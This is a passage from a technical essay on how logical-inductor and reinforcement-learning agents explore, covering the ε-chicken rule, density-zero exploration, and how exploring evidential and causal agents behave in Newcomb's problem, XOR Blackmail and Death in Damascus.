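    if Pₙ("Aₙ = 5") < ε: return 5
    if Pₙ("Aₙ = 10") < ε: return 10
    if Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) > Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10): return 5
    otherwise: return 10
```

Pₙ is the market's price on day *n*, Uₙ is the agent's utility, and Eₙ is the expectation that follows from the prices. The last two lines are the original agent, and the first two add the ε-chicken rule. Without that rule, a rich trader could keep the agent taking the $5 bill forever. For a small ε, the first two lines can't both apply for long, because the agent takes exactly one of the bills and the two prices come to add up to about $1.

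Suppose ε is 0.05 and the agent prefers the ten. If the market always priced "the agent takes the five" at 2 cents, the agent would take the five every day, and a trader who bought one share a day would gain 98 cents each time. If the price were always 10 cents, the agent would take the ten every day, and a trader who sold a share would keep the 10 cents. Traders therefore push the price toward 5 cents, until no efficient trader can predict whether the price will end up just above or just below that. The agent takes the five on the days when the price ends up below.

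Garrabrant shows that the agent takes the ten on all but about a fraction ε of the days. More exactly, the *lower density* of the days on which it takes the five is at most ε. The fraction of fives so far keeps returning to ε or below, or arbitrarily close to it, but may rise well above ε in between. In the discussion after his talk *What would I do?*, Garrabrant confirms that an agent of this kind can make the same choice many times in a row. Its choices are unpredictable but not independent of one another.

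Garrabrant and colleagues give an example of how this can happen even when every price is reasonable. They consider sentences in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each group has its own very distant digit of π, and its sentences are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. If nobody can predict the digit, 50 cents is the right price for each sentence. But if the group of 1,000 is true, at least 90 percent of the sentences so far are true, and if the next group is false, that fraction falls to at most 10 percent, and it can keep swinging like this forever.

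They also prove that such swings die out if a fast program can determine the outcome of each forecast before the market makes the next one. The average difference between price and truth then goes to zero, and the agent's rate of exploration settles at ε.

### A sentence about its own price

The program above ties exploration to a particular action. A variant first decides whether to explore and then chooses the action. It uses a sentence Sₙ that refers to its own price:

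Sₙ is true exactly when Pₙ(Sₙ) < ε.

Logicians can construct such a sentence with Gödel's diagonal lemma, a standard way to make a sentence refer to itself. The agent explores on day *n* if Sₙ is true.

Sₙ is like the paradoxical sentence that is true when its own price is below 50 cents, except that its threshold is ε. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, the price of such a sentence converges to the threshold. If the price stayed clearly below ε, Sₙ would be true and buyers would make unlimited profits, and if it stayed clearly above, sellers would. For ε = 0.05, the price ends up so close to 5 cents that an efficient trader sees a 5 percent chance that it is below the threshold. If that chance looked any higher, traders would buy Sₙ and drive the price up.

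Suppose an efficient program could pick out days on which the agent explores 20 percent of the time. A trader could run the program and buy a share of Sₙ for 5 cents on each of those days. The shares would be worth 20 cents on average, so the trader would gain an average of 15 cents per share, and its total profit would grow without limit. No efficient trader can do this to a logical inductor, so in the long run no efficient program can predict exploration much better than by always giving it a probability of ε.

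When the agent explores, it takes the action to which the market assigns the lowest probability, given that the agent is exploring. Suppose there are three actions and the agent takes one of them in fewer than a third of its exploration steps. The market's conditional probability for that action then falls below the others, and the agent takes it at the next exploration step. Each action therefore gets an equal share of the exploration steps, and the agent takes each one with a limiting frequency of at least ε/|A|, where |A| is the number of actions. With ε = 0.06 and three actions, this minimum is 2 percent each. The agent takes its preferred action more often, because it also takes it whenever it isn't exploring.

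### Pseudorandom and random exploration

In his talk, Garrabrant sums up the method as predicting what you would do and then doing the opposite. The result looks random to any efficient observer, but the agent is a deterministic program. An observer with enough computing power to calculate the market's price for day *n* precisely can predict whether the agent will explore.

A random number generator outside the agent doesn't have this weakness, as long as no predictor can see its output. It also makes the exploration steps independent, so the fraction of days spent exploring approaches ε without long runs. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that a logical inductor could have access to randomness if the market received one random bit a day, but don't develop the idea.

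A designer might sometimes want others to foresee when an agent will explore. *Predictable Exploration* considers an agent that decides using a market that has run for less time, so that other agents who run their markets for longer can predict its exploration. But the shorter running time also makes the agent less intelligent.

With either source, the agent mustn't learn too early whether it is about to explore. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that knew it wasn't about to explore could treat this as a separate case and fail to apply what it had learned from exploring. In the market, a rich trader could offer contracts on the payoff of the ten, conditional on the agent taking the ten on a day without exploration. An agent that rejects the ten never takes it on such a day, so the contracts would always lapse and their price could stay wrong forever. If the agent can't tell whether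 it is about to explore, it has to use the price conditional only on taking the ten, and its exploration steps supply evidence about that price.

### Why the rich trader now loses money

The trader that kept the original agent taking the five did so by selling contracts on the ten at 1 cent each, which always lapsed because the agent never took the ten. If the agent now takes the ten on 5 percent of days, the trader loses 99 cents per contract on those days, or an average of about 5 cents per contract per day. A trader with $1,000,000 that sells 1,000 contracts every day would go bankrupt after roughly 20,000 days. The traders who bought the contracts get its money and can use it to push the price toward the true payoff.

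The rich trader might try to avoid these losses by preventing exploration. The exploration rule makes the agent take the ten only when the price of "the agent takes the ten" is below 5 cents, so the trader could buy enough shares to keep the price just above 5 cents. But the agent would then take the five, and the shares would be worthless. The trader would lose about 5 cents per share every day, so it would still run out of money.

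Once the trader can no longer control the prices, the market's estimate for the ten converges to 1, and the agent prefers the ten, taking the five only when it explores.

Exploration is also necessary for an agent that makes decisions without comparing expected utilities. In his talk, Garrabrant describes a game in which an agent always wins if it goes left and wins half the time if it goes right. The agent asks the market how likely it is to have gone left, given that it won, and then goes left with that probability. If it goes left with probability *p*, the new probability is

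p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p).

Starting from one half, repeated updates give 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9, approaching 1. But if *p* is zero, the new probability is also zero, so an agent that never goes left would never start. The exploration rule prevents this, and the agent ends up going left except when it explores, just like an agent that compares its chances of winning.

### When the agent learns the best action

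Demski proved a convergence theorem for two agents that explore using the sentence Sₙ. *LIEDT*, an evidential agent built on a logical inductor, rates each action by its expected utility given that the agent takes it. *LICDT*, an attempt at a causal agent, rates each action by its expected utility given that the agent takes it in an exploration step.

The theorem assumes that the utility depends only on the action, doesn't change from day to day or from agent to agent, and is different for every action. Under these conditions, LIEDT and LICDT converge to the same probabilities for their actions. The proof has three steps:

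1. Exploration keeps the probability of every action above zero, so evidence about each action keeps coming in.
2. The logical inductor therefore learns each action's utility as accurately as one likes.
3. Once the errors are small enough to put the actions in the right order, the agent takes the best action except when it explores.

Suppose the three actions are worth 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The agent identifies the best one as soon as every estimate is off by less than 0.1. With ε = 0.06, it then takes the best action 96 percent of the time and each of the others 2 percent of the time.

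The utilities have to differ because an estimate can approach the true value without ever reaching it. If two actions were both worth 1, tiny errors would determine which one looked better, and the order could keep changing. The condition that utility depends only on the action is much more restrictive. It excludes Newcomb's problem, where the payoff also depends on a forecast. The theorem gives no useful bound on how long learning takes, because the guarantees for logical inductors don't include one.

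### Why rare actions have less reliable estimates

Dividing by an action's probability magnifies errors in its conditional estimate. An error of δ in the quantity being divided becomes an error of

δ / P(A).

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example of how dividing prices can produce an impossible conditional probability before the market's prices reflect the meaning of "and". On day 17, the market might price a sentence ψ at 1 cent and "φ and ψ" at 12 cents, although "φ and ψ" can't be more likely than ψ alone. Dividing the second price by the first gives φ a probability of 1,200 percent given ψ. Their definition therefore caps conditional probabilities at 1, which rules out values above 1 but doesn't make the estimate accurate.

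With two actions and ε = 0.05, an agent takes its rejected action with probability 0.025, so dividing by that probability multiplies any error by 40. To know the action's value to within 0.1, the agent needs a numerator accurate to within 0.0025, or to within 0.00025 if ε = 0.005. A smaller ε therefore wastes less reward on bad actions but requires more accurate prices.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence gives another logical inductor, even if each day adds a new sentence to the condition. This doesn't solve the agent's problem, because the result holds only if the sentences can all be true together. The agent conditions on a different sentence each day, "I take the ten today", and most of these sentences are false if it usually rejects the ten.

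With a constant ε, division multiplies the market's errors by a fixed number, so the estimates become accurate as those errors shrink to zero. If ε also shrinks, the errors have to shrink faster than ε, which the general theorems about logical inductors don't guarantee.

### Exploring less and less often

Like a reinforcement learner, an agent with a constant ε keeps taking bad actions at the same rate. *Density zero exploration* describes Garrabrant's proposal for avoiding this, which is to let the probability of exploring fall toward zero so that the fraction of days spent exploring does too. If actions have only short-term effects, the agent's behavior then becomes optimal in the limit.

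The agent still has to explore infinitely often, or a rich trader could discredit a good action forever at a limited cost. Exploring with probability 1/n on day *n* meets both requirements, as it does for reinforcement learners. But a trader in a logical inductor can choose the days on which it discredits the best action. Suppose it does so only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The exploration probabilities on those days are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1, so the trader can expect only a limited loss. If the decisions on those days are especially important, the agent may lose much of the available value.

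| Exploration probability on day n | Limit | Total over all days | Total over days 2, 4, 8, ... |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | Infinite | Infinite |
| 1/2ⁿ | 0 | 1 | About 0.3 |
| 1/n | 0 | Infinite | 1 |
| Garrabrant's proposal | 0 | Infinite | Infinite |

The problem is worse when exploration depends on market prices. In the discussion of *What would I do?*, Garrabrant describes traders that act only on extremely rare days, when the threshold for exploration is tiny. One trader discredits a good action, and another buys shares of "the agent takes this action" to keep their price just above the threshold, so the agent never explores the action on those days. The shares become worthless, but they are so cheap that the total loss is limited. A constant ε prevents this because the shares never become cheap.

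Garrabrant's solution is to make the agent explore infinitely often on every set of days that an efficient program can pick out. Efficient traders can't single out any other sets. The designer gives each such set X a positive weight p(X), with the weights adding up to 1. On day *n*, the agent explores with probability

Σ p(X) / k(X, n),

where the sum runs over the sets that contain day *n*, and k(X, n) is the day's position in the set: 1 for its earliest day, 2 for the next, and so on. For each set, the probabilities add up to at least p(X) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...), which is infinite. The probability on a given day still falls to zero, because each set's contribution does and the weights add up to only 1.

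Suppose the set of days 2, 4, 8 and so on has weight 0.01. Its twentieth day is day 1,048,576, when the agent explores with probability at least 0.01/20 = 0.0005, over 500 times 1/n. The exploration probabilities over the whole set sum to infinity, but the sum can grow very slowly. If only this set's own weight counts, the expected number of explorations reaches one after about 10⁴³ days from the set. The guarantee is therefore of theoretical interest but offers little protection over any realistic period.

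### When results arrive late

The proposal sets the probabilities of exploration, but an agent that explores by self-reference has no random draw to ensure that it explores, so one has to prove that it does from the behavior of the traders. *A difficulty with density zero exploration* identifies a gap in the obvious proof.

Suppose that the threshold for exploration is 1/k on the k-th day of some infinite set of days, and that the agent explores on only finitely many of them. On the other days the exploration sentence is false, so its price must have been at least 1/k. A trader that sells one share of the sentence on each day in the set therefore receives at least 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., minus finitely many terms, and this sum grows without limit. The trader pays out $1 only finitely many times, so it would exploit the market. No trader can exploit a logical inductor, so the agent must explore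 on infinitely many of these days.

The gap appears when results about whether the agent explored take a long time to reach the market. Until a result arrives, each share the trader has sold on it counts as a possible debt of $1. Suppose the result for the *k*-th day arrives only on day 2*k* of the set. A trader that sells a share every day has about *k* unsettled shares by then, so its possible debt grows without limit. A trader exploits the market only if its possible losses are limited, so this one doesn't count as exploiting it.

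The trader could instead limit its debt by waiting for each result before selling again. It would then sell on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, but if prices stay close to the threshold, it would receive only about 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., or $2 in total. With a constant ε of 0.05, waiting would not limit the trader's profit in this way, because it would still receive at least 5 cents each time.

An update to the post repairs the proof with an assumption about feedback. There must be a function *f*, with f(n) greater than *n*, that picks out a series of days f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on. f(n) must be computable in time polynomial in f(n), and the result for day f(n) must arrive within a fixed multiple of f(n+1) days. The chosen days can be very far apart, so the delays can be long. Garrabrant and colleagues use essentially the same condition to prove that forecasts with good feedback become unbiased.

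The repair works because Garrabrant's proposal gives these widely spaced days their own weight. On the *k*-th of them, the threshold is at least a fixed number divided by *k*, however late that day comes. If the agent stops exploring on those days, a trader can wait for the results and still make unlimited profits. The agent must therefore explore on infinitely many of them, which means it also explores on infinitely many days of any larger set that contains them. The post's author expects the agent to explore on infinitely many days even without the feedback assumption, but the obvious proof doesn't establish this.

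## Why exploration makes evidential agents choose like causal ones

Exploration corrects a false estimate of the ten because the bill is worth $10 whether the agent takes it out of habit or in an exploration step. In Newcomb's problem, however, the predictor fills the opaque box according to the choice it expects. Suppose an agent nearly always takes one box, and takes both only in rare exploration steps that the predictor can't foresee. In those steps it finds the million in the opaque box and collects the extra $1,000, so its records show that two-boxing pays more. But if it made a habit of two-boxing, the predictor would come to expect this and leave the opaque box empty. Exploration shows what an action yields when the predictor didn't expect it, so the data don't show how a settled habit affects the prediction.

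The same thing could happen on real roads. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in which a self-driving car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day. The trial therefore measures the effect of driving carefully for a day, but not the effect of a reputation for careful driving. The trial's results could well favor careful driving, because the drop in accidents outweighs the longer trips. But once many cars that drive carefully are on the road, other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks and start cutting them off, which makes trips much longer and removes some of the safety benefit.

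### Newcomb's problem with a logical inductor

Demski studied a version of Newcomb's problem for LIEDT, the exploring agent that rates each action by its expected utility given that it takes the action. The predictor uses the same logical inductor as the agent, so it can forecast the agent's choice only as well as the agent can. Let P be the market's price for "the agent takes one box". The predictor puts 10 units in the opaque box with probability P, and an agent that takes only this box gives up 1 unit. The agent's utility is

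- 10 × P − 1 if it takes one box,
- 10 × P if it takes both.

A logical inductor learns its own current prices to high accuracy, so P is a known number when the agent compares its options. Both expectations contain the same P, and two-boxing is always better by 1. Exploration keeps giving the market evidence about both actions, so the market's estimates approach these values. Demski proves that LIEDT therefore converges to taking both boxes on every non-exploration round.

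With ε = 0.05, each action has a probability of at least 0.025, and the payoffs are as follows:

| Agent's habit | P | Payoff for one box | Payoff for both boxes | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 0.975 | 8.75 | 9.75 | 8.78 |
| Both boxes | 0.025 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

A habit of one-boxing earns far more than a habit of two-boxing, and their averages approach 9 and 0 as ε shrinks. But each day the agent's habit has already fixed P, so the agent compares only the two payoffs within a row. An agent that starts as a one-boxer sees that two-boxing would earn it 1 more, switches, and ends up in the second row. It can't keep earning 9.75 by surprising the predictor, because a logical inductor would learn any such pattern.

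The usual evidential argument for taking one box doesn't apply here, because the agent learns nothing about the forecast from its action that it didn't already know from the price.

LIEDT takes one box instead if the predictor is perfect and foresees exploration steps too. One-boxing then always yields 10 − 1 = 9 and two-boxing always yields 0, and LIEDT learns this difference by exploring.

A simple extension, which is not part of Demski's analysis, covers predictors between these two extremes. Suppose the predictor foresees a share *d* of the agent's exploratory choices and otherwise relies on P. In exploration steps, the average payoffs are

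- 10 × [d + (1 − d) × P] − 1 for one box,
- 10 × (1 − d) × P for both boxes.

The difference is 10d − 1, so one-boxing looks better when d exceeds 1/10, that is, when the predictor foresees more than a tenth of exploratory choices. LIEDT also counts the rounds on which it isn't exploring, but for a small ε this barely changes the threshold. What the agent learns therefore depends on how well the predictor foresees exploration, even though the agent rarely explores.

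The threshold is the same for an agent that compares whole policies and knows how the predictor works. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tested such an agent with prizes of 10 and 1. It took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55 percent. A predictor this accurate can be thought of as being right for certain a tenth of the time and guessing otherwise. The researchers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it didn't have to learn them from trials.

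### Two ways of taking the same action

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives a similar example with the two bills. The agent's utility is

Uₙ = (Aₙ + 100 × Pₙ(Aₙ = 5)) / 1000,

so it gets a small reward for taking the ten and a much larger one if the market expects it to take the five. For any given price, the ten is better by 0.005. The agent learns to take the ten and earns about 0.01 per round, although an agent known for taking the five would earn about 0.1.

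According to Garrabrant, an agent that explores may take an action either because it has the highest expected utility or because the exploration rule requires it. These two cases can differ in how long the program runs and, more importantly, in how predictable the action is. The agent uses what it learned when the action was unpredictable to judge an action that would become predictable if chosen regularly.

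Another of his examples is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both are better off if both cooperate. Suppose the agent's opponent has similar computing power and tries to imitate it. If the agent starts out cooperating, the opponent cooperates too. When the agent defects in an exploration step, the opponent doesn't predict this and still cooperates, so the agent earns a high reward. The agent learns to defect, and the opponent gradually learns to expect this and defects as well. The agent ends up worse off, but it regards the opponent's behavior as independent of its own choice.

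### XOR Blackmail

LICDT, the attempt at a causal agent, judges each action only by what happens in exploration steps. This works like a randomized clinical trial, where chance decides who gets a drug, so a difference between the groups can't be due to whatever makes some people choose the drug. In Demski's version of Newcomb's problem, P is the same in exploration steps as on other rounds, so LICDT takes both boxes too.

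Decision theorists often cite XOR Blackmail as a problem in which CDT does better than EDT. A disaster that costs the agent 2 units happens with probability 0.01, and the agent can't predict it. A blackmailer can predict both the disaster and the agent's response to a letter demanding 1 unit. It sends the letter if exactly one of two things is true: the disaster happens, or the agent would pay. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or".) The outcomes are:

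| | Disaster | No disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Agent would pay | No letter, loses 2 | Letter, pays 1 |
| Agent would refuse | Letter, loses 2 | No letter, loses nothing |

An agent that always pays loses an average of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.01 per round, while one that always refuses loses only 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. Paying changes only when the letter arrives, not whether the disaster happens.

On the usual account, a CDT agent refuses because its payment can't affect the disaster, while an EDT agent pays because, once it has the letter, refusing would be evidence of a disaster. But Demski proves that LICDT learns to pay. Whenever the agent has a letter and explores, it loses 1 if it pays, because there is no disaster, and 2 if it refuses, because there is one. LICDT therefore estimates paying at −1 and refusing at −2, so it pays.

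The agent's random trial misleads it because the blackmailer chooses which rounds the trial includes. Over all rounds, the disaster is equally common whether the agent would pay or refuse. But the agent looks only at rounds with a letter, and the blackmailer, who also foresees exploration steps, sends a letter only if the agent would pay and there is no disaster, or would refuse and there is one. A clinical trial would fail in the same way if someone who already knew the results chose which patients to include. The proof requires the agent to try both responses after receiving a letter, which ε-chicken may not ensure against a perfect predictor.

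LIEDT and LICDT therefore behave alike in both problems, and what matters is how much the predictor knows:

| | Predictor knows no more than the agent | Perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both agents take both boxes | Both agents take one box |
| XOR Blackmail | Both agents refuse | Both agents pay |

Demski gives part of this pattern without a proof. The pattern doesn't match either theory as philosophers usually describe it, since CDT takes both boxes even when the predictor is perfect. LICDT doesn't take both boxes in that case, because it learns about causes only from its own experiments. If a forecast always matches its exploratory choices, the results are the same as if the choice had caused the forecast, so LICDT treats the forecast as an effect of the choice, even though the forecast came first.

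### When the two agents agree

LIEDT and LICDT can choose differently if an action's outcome depends on whether the agent took it deliberately or as exploration. Suppose the left path pays 10 when the agent takes it deliberately and nothing when it takes it in an exploration step, while the right path always pays 5. LICDT rates the left path at 0 and goes right. With ε = 0.05, a LIEDT agent that usually goes left rates the left path at about 9.7, because about 97% of its trips down that path are deliberate, so it keeps going left. A LIEDT agent that usually goes right takes the left path only when exploring, so it rates that path at 0 and keeps going right.

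Demski excludes such cases because an environment that rewards an agent's reasons for acting could be set up to punish any given decision theory. He calls a problem *deterministically fair* if the payoff depends only on the action and on the probabilities the agent's own logical inductor assigns to its actions. His version of Newcomb's problem is deterministically fair, since the payoff depends on P and on the choice, but the example with the two paths is not.

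Demski's conjecture covers deterministically fair problems in which the expected payoffs change continuously with the action probabilities. He conjectured that any pattern of behavior LIEDT can converge to with some logical inductor is one LICDT can also converge to with some logical inductor, and vice versa. He couldn't prove this, and his convergence theorem covers only problems where the payoff depends on the action alone.

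Even if the conjecture is true, the two agents may act differently in some problems. Suppose an agent plays a game against an opponent with the same action probabilities. Each player gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise. The agent should choose *a* if the opponent almost always chooses *a*, and *b* if the opponent almost always chooses *b*. One agent could therefore settle on *a* and the other on *b*, depending on the early prices in their markets. The conjecture also allows for agents that never settle on an action.

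### Exploration or self-knowledge?

Garrabrant's explanation suggests that exploration distorts evidential reasoning. An EDT agent should consider what its choice indicates about the forecast, but an exploring agent learns only from choices that indicate nothing about it. Demski's explanation is instead that an agent that knows itself well enough would take both boxes even without exploring. If it knows its own tendencies, and the predictor knows nothing more, its choice adds no evidence about the forecast.

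Demski's explanation relies on ratifiability, an idea from philosophy. A choice is *ratifiable* if it still looks best once the agent is confident of making it. If the agent is confident that it will take one box, P is close to 1, so one box is worth about 9 and both are worth about 10, and one-boxing isn't ratifiable. If it is confident that it will take both, P is close to 0 and two-boxing is still better by 1, so two-boxing is ratifiable. Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, originally proposed this test to make EDT agree with CDT where the two conflict. A logical inductor in effect applies the test automatically, because it learns the agent's habits before the agent chooses.

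Suppose a LIEDT agent that never explores has always taken one box, and P is close to 1. Two-boxing would pay about 10, and if the market estimated this correctly, the agent would switch. But bets on two-boxing never settle because the agent never two-boxes, so a rich trader could keep its estimated value at 0. The agent would then go on taking one box and earn 9 per round, doing well only because it was wrong about what two-boxing would pay. In this problem, exploration removes that false belief rather than introducing an error into the agent's reasoning.

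Exploration is more clearly the cause of the mistake when the predictor knows more about the agent's deliberate choices than the agent does but can't foresee exploration. Suppose it predicts every deliberate choice correctly and expects the agent to make that same choice in exploration steps. Deliberate one-boxing then earns a reward of 9, and deliberate two-boxing earns 0. But an agent that usually takes one box tries two-boxing only in exploration steps, when the predictor expects one-boxing, so it finds that two-boxing earns 10. Exploration has hidden the forecast's dependence on what the agent decides. The agent switches to deliberate two-boxing, which the predictor foresees, and earns 0.

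### The tickle defense

Philosophers have asked whether careful thought alone, without exploration, would lead an EDT agent to take both boxes. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, reviews the *tickle defense*, the kind of argument Eells used. Imagine you feel a tickle in your little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once you know whether you feel the tickle, your choice gives you no further evidence about the box, so you may as well take both. For Eells, a rational agent's knowledge of its own beliefs and desires serves as the tickle.

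Brian Skyrms found a problem with this argument by modeling how an agent makes up its mind. In his model, the agent becomes more likely to choose whichever option currently has the higher expected utility. With the standard prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, one-boxing has the higher expected utility as long as the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001, the ratio of the two prizes. Skyrms assumed that this difference shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of either choice.

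An undecided agent starts with a large gap, so it moves toward taking one box. The gap shrinks as the agent becomes more certain, and when the gap reaches 0.001, the two options look equally good. The agent stops there, nearly sure that it will take one box. An agent that starts out almost certain of two-boxing has a small gap and ends up taking both boxes. On this model, self-knowledge doesn't always make EDT agree with CDT.

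Huttegger objects that the undecided agent stops deliberating too early. When it stops, its choice still carries some evidence about the box, so it could learn more by reflecting on its own attitudes. In his model, the gap keeps closing as the agent deliberates, whether or not the agent is close to certain. The agent may lean toward one-boxing at first, but it starts to favor two-boxing once the gap falls below 0.001, and it always ends up taking both boxes.

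This depends on the agent being able to discover everything that links its choice to the forecast. Huttegger accepts that this may be impossible if the predictor knows more than the agent does about how the agent decides. An EDT agent may then still take one box. He considers this lack of self-knowledge odd, because it means that something besides the agent's beliefs, desires and decision rule influences its choice. He answers Lewis's objection that decision theory should also guide agents with imperfect self-knowledge by saying that his aim is to compare the best versions of the two theories.

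In both Huttegger's model and Demski's result for LIEDT, an evidential agent takes both boxes when the predictor knows no more about it than it knows about itself. Huttegger's agent comes to this choice by reflection alone, without the exploration used in Demski's result. This supports the view that self-knowledge is enough to produce two-boxing in such cases. It doesn't show that two-boxing is the better policy, and in Demski's problem the two-boxer ends up with almost nothing.

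In mid-2017, Demski began to argue that evidential and causal decision theory are the same theory in the cases that matter most, as he describes in *CDT=EDT?*. He later gave up this view. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, he notes that all his arguments for it assumed that every action has a positive probability, and that he had relied heavily on exploration to justify this assumption. A perfect predictor can make the probability of an action zero even for an agent that explores. His arguments also assumed that an agent always takes its observations at face value, which rules out the possibility that it is inside the predictor's simulation. He proposed a broader view that also covers updateless decision theory, but he no longer endorses that direction either.

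### What reinforcement learners can converge to

Reinforcement learners can have the same problem without reasoning about themselves. Bell and colleagues study *Newcomblike decision processes*, in which rewards and changes of state depend on both the agent's action and its *policy* (the probability of each action in each state). In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the policy but not which action the agent will draw from it. An agent that always takes one box gets 10, and one that always takes both gets 5. An agent that takes both when the predictor expects it to take one gets 15.

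Bell and colleagues note that this differs from the usual version of the problem, in which the predictor predicts the action itself with a fixed accuracy. That version is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, because the average reward for each action is fixed. The earlier paper *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reported experiments in which unmodified learners, including SARSA with ε = 0.1, learned the action with the highest expected utility in a form of Newcomb's problem. This is the expected result if each action has a fixed average reward.

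When rewards depend on the policy, Bell and colleagues prove that a value learner can converge only to a *strongly ratifiable* policy. This means that every action the policy takes must be among the best available, given that the agent follows this policy. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The agent becomes greedy in the limit.
- If its policy converges, its action values converge to the true values under that policy.

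Q-learning and SARSA with a table of values satisfy the second assumption if the usual convergence conditions hold, including infinite exploration, and the environment responds continuously to changes in the policy. The theorem also applies to learners without a table if their values become accurate.

The proof shows that an agent with any other policy would eventually notice a better action and switch to it. Suppose the agent's policy converged to taking one box. The agent would still explore taking both boxes infinitely often, and it would get 15 almost every time it did, because the predictor would expect it to take one. Its value estimates would approach 10 for one box and 15 for both. Once they were accurate enough, the agent would start taking both boxes almost every time, so its policy couldn't have converged to taking one.

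Without infinite exploration, the learner's limiting policy only has to be *weakly ratifiable*. All the actions it takes must have the same value, but an action it never takes may be better. Any policy that always takes the same action is weakly ratifiable, including one-boxing, so a greedy learner that happens to start with one box can stay with it forever. Lock-in costs the agent money in the five-and-ten problem, but here it earns the agent twice as much as the only strongly ratifiable policy would.

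Whether a ratifiable policy is a good one depends on the problem. Bell and colleagues also consider *Death in Damascus*, in which Death knows the agent's policy and goes to the city where he expects the agent to be. The agent gets 10 if it escapes and 0 if it doesn't. If it always goes to the same city, it always dies. Its best policy is to choose between the two cities with equal probability, which gives it an average of 5. This is also the only strongly ratifiable policy.

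### Learners that never settle

Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to the policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, an ε-greedy agent takes its preferred action almost every time once ε is small, so it can never settle on choosing each city half the time. If it prefers Damascus, Death goes there, and the agent learns by exploring that Aleppo is safer. When it switches to Aleppo, Death follows, and Damascus becomes safer.

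A *softmax* agent can mix its actions more evenly because it gives actions with similar values similar probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly it favors the higher values. To test whether such agents find the right mixture, Bell and colleagues changed Death in Damascus so that being caught in Aleppo gives 5. The best and only ratifiable policy is then to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, which makes both cities worth about 6.7. They simulated at least 20,000 runs of 5,000 rounds for each rate of lowering the temperature. The agents reliably found the mixture if the temperature fell slowly enough. If it falls too fast, an agent can become nearly greedy before its values are accurate.

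Slow cooling isn't always enough to make the policy converge. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions and proved that a softmax agent's policy almost surely never converges on it. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each action a third of the time, and when the agent comes close to this policy, the rewards push it away again.

Bell and colleagues suspect that the same happens in a much simpler game, a form of rock-paper-scissors where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −10. The opponent plays each move with the same probability as the agent. An agent that mostly plays rock finds that paper does better, switches to paper, then finds that scissors do better, and so on. In five runs with ε = 0.01, the agents kept cycling through the moves, and each cycle took longer than the last. The agents' value estimates were averages over all past rewards, so each new result changed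 them less. The researchers couldn't prove that the cycling goes on forever.

The share of rounds on which a learner takes each action can converge even if its policy keeps changing. Bell and colleagues prove that, for agents whose exploration fades to zero, all actions with a positive share in the limit must give the same reward when the agent always takes them. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that always one-boxes earns 10 and one that always two-boxes earns 5. If the shares converge, the agent must therefore take one of these actions on nearly all rounds, but that action doesn't have to be two-boxing.

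The following calculation, which uses the payoffs from Demski's problem but isn't in either source, shows how a learner could keep taking one box most of the time. Suppose an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.05 values each action at its average past reward, and the predictor always knows the agent's current policy. The agent starts by taking one box and gets 8.75 a round. The first time it explores two-boxing, it gets 9.75, so it deliberately takes both boxes on the next round. But the predictor now expects this, and the agent gets only 0.25. Its average for two-boxing falls to 5, and it goes back to taking one box.

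The agent then needs eight more exploratory rewards of 9.75 to raise the average for two-boxing above 8.75, and a single deliberate attempt brings it back down. The agent deliberately two-boxes only about once in 340 rounds and earns about 8.75 a round overall. The theorem about ratifiable policies doesn't rule this out, because these brief switches keep the agent's policy from converging. However, an agent that starts by two-boxing gets 0.25 when it two-boxes and −0.75 when it explores one-boxing, so it keeps two-boxing.

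The first agent does well because its average for two-boxing mixes exploratory rounds, when the predictor expected one box, with deliberate rounds, when it expected both. LIEDT doesn't mix them because it knows the current price P, and at any given price two-boxing is better by 1. Its estimates are therefore more accurate for the round it is about to play, but they lead it to two-box habitually, which earns far less.

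## Predictors and opponents that react to randomizing

A perfect predictor can do more than forecast an exploration step. It can also decide whether the agent ever reaches the situation in which it would have explored. In *transparent Newcomb*, both boxes are made of glass and the small one holds $100. The predictor simulates the agent in front of a large box containing $1,000, and fills the real large box only if the simulated agent takes that box alone. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Demski points out that ε-chicken forces an agent to take both boxes here. With ε = 0.05, his argument runs as follows:

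1. The agent sees a full large box only on rounds when it will take one box.
2. Suppose it saw a full box on infinitely many rounds. It would always take one box on those rounds, so the market would become almost certain that it takes one box whenever it sees a full one.
3. Once that probability passed 95 percent, the probability of taking both would fall below ε, and the rule would make the agent take both.
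4. The predictor would foresee this and leave the large box empty.

The agent can therefore see a full box only finitely often. After that, the predictor keeps finding that the exploration rule would make the agent take both boxes, and the agent earns at most $100 a round instead of $1,000.

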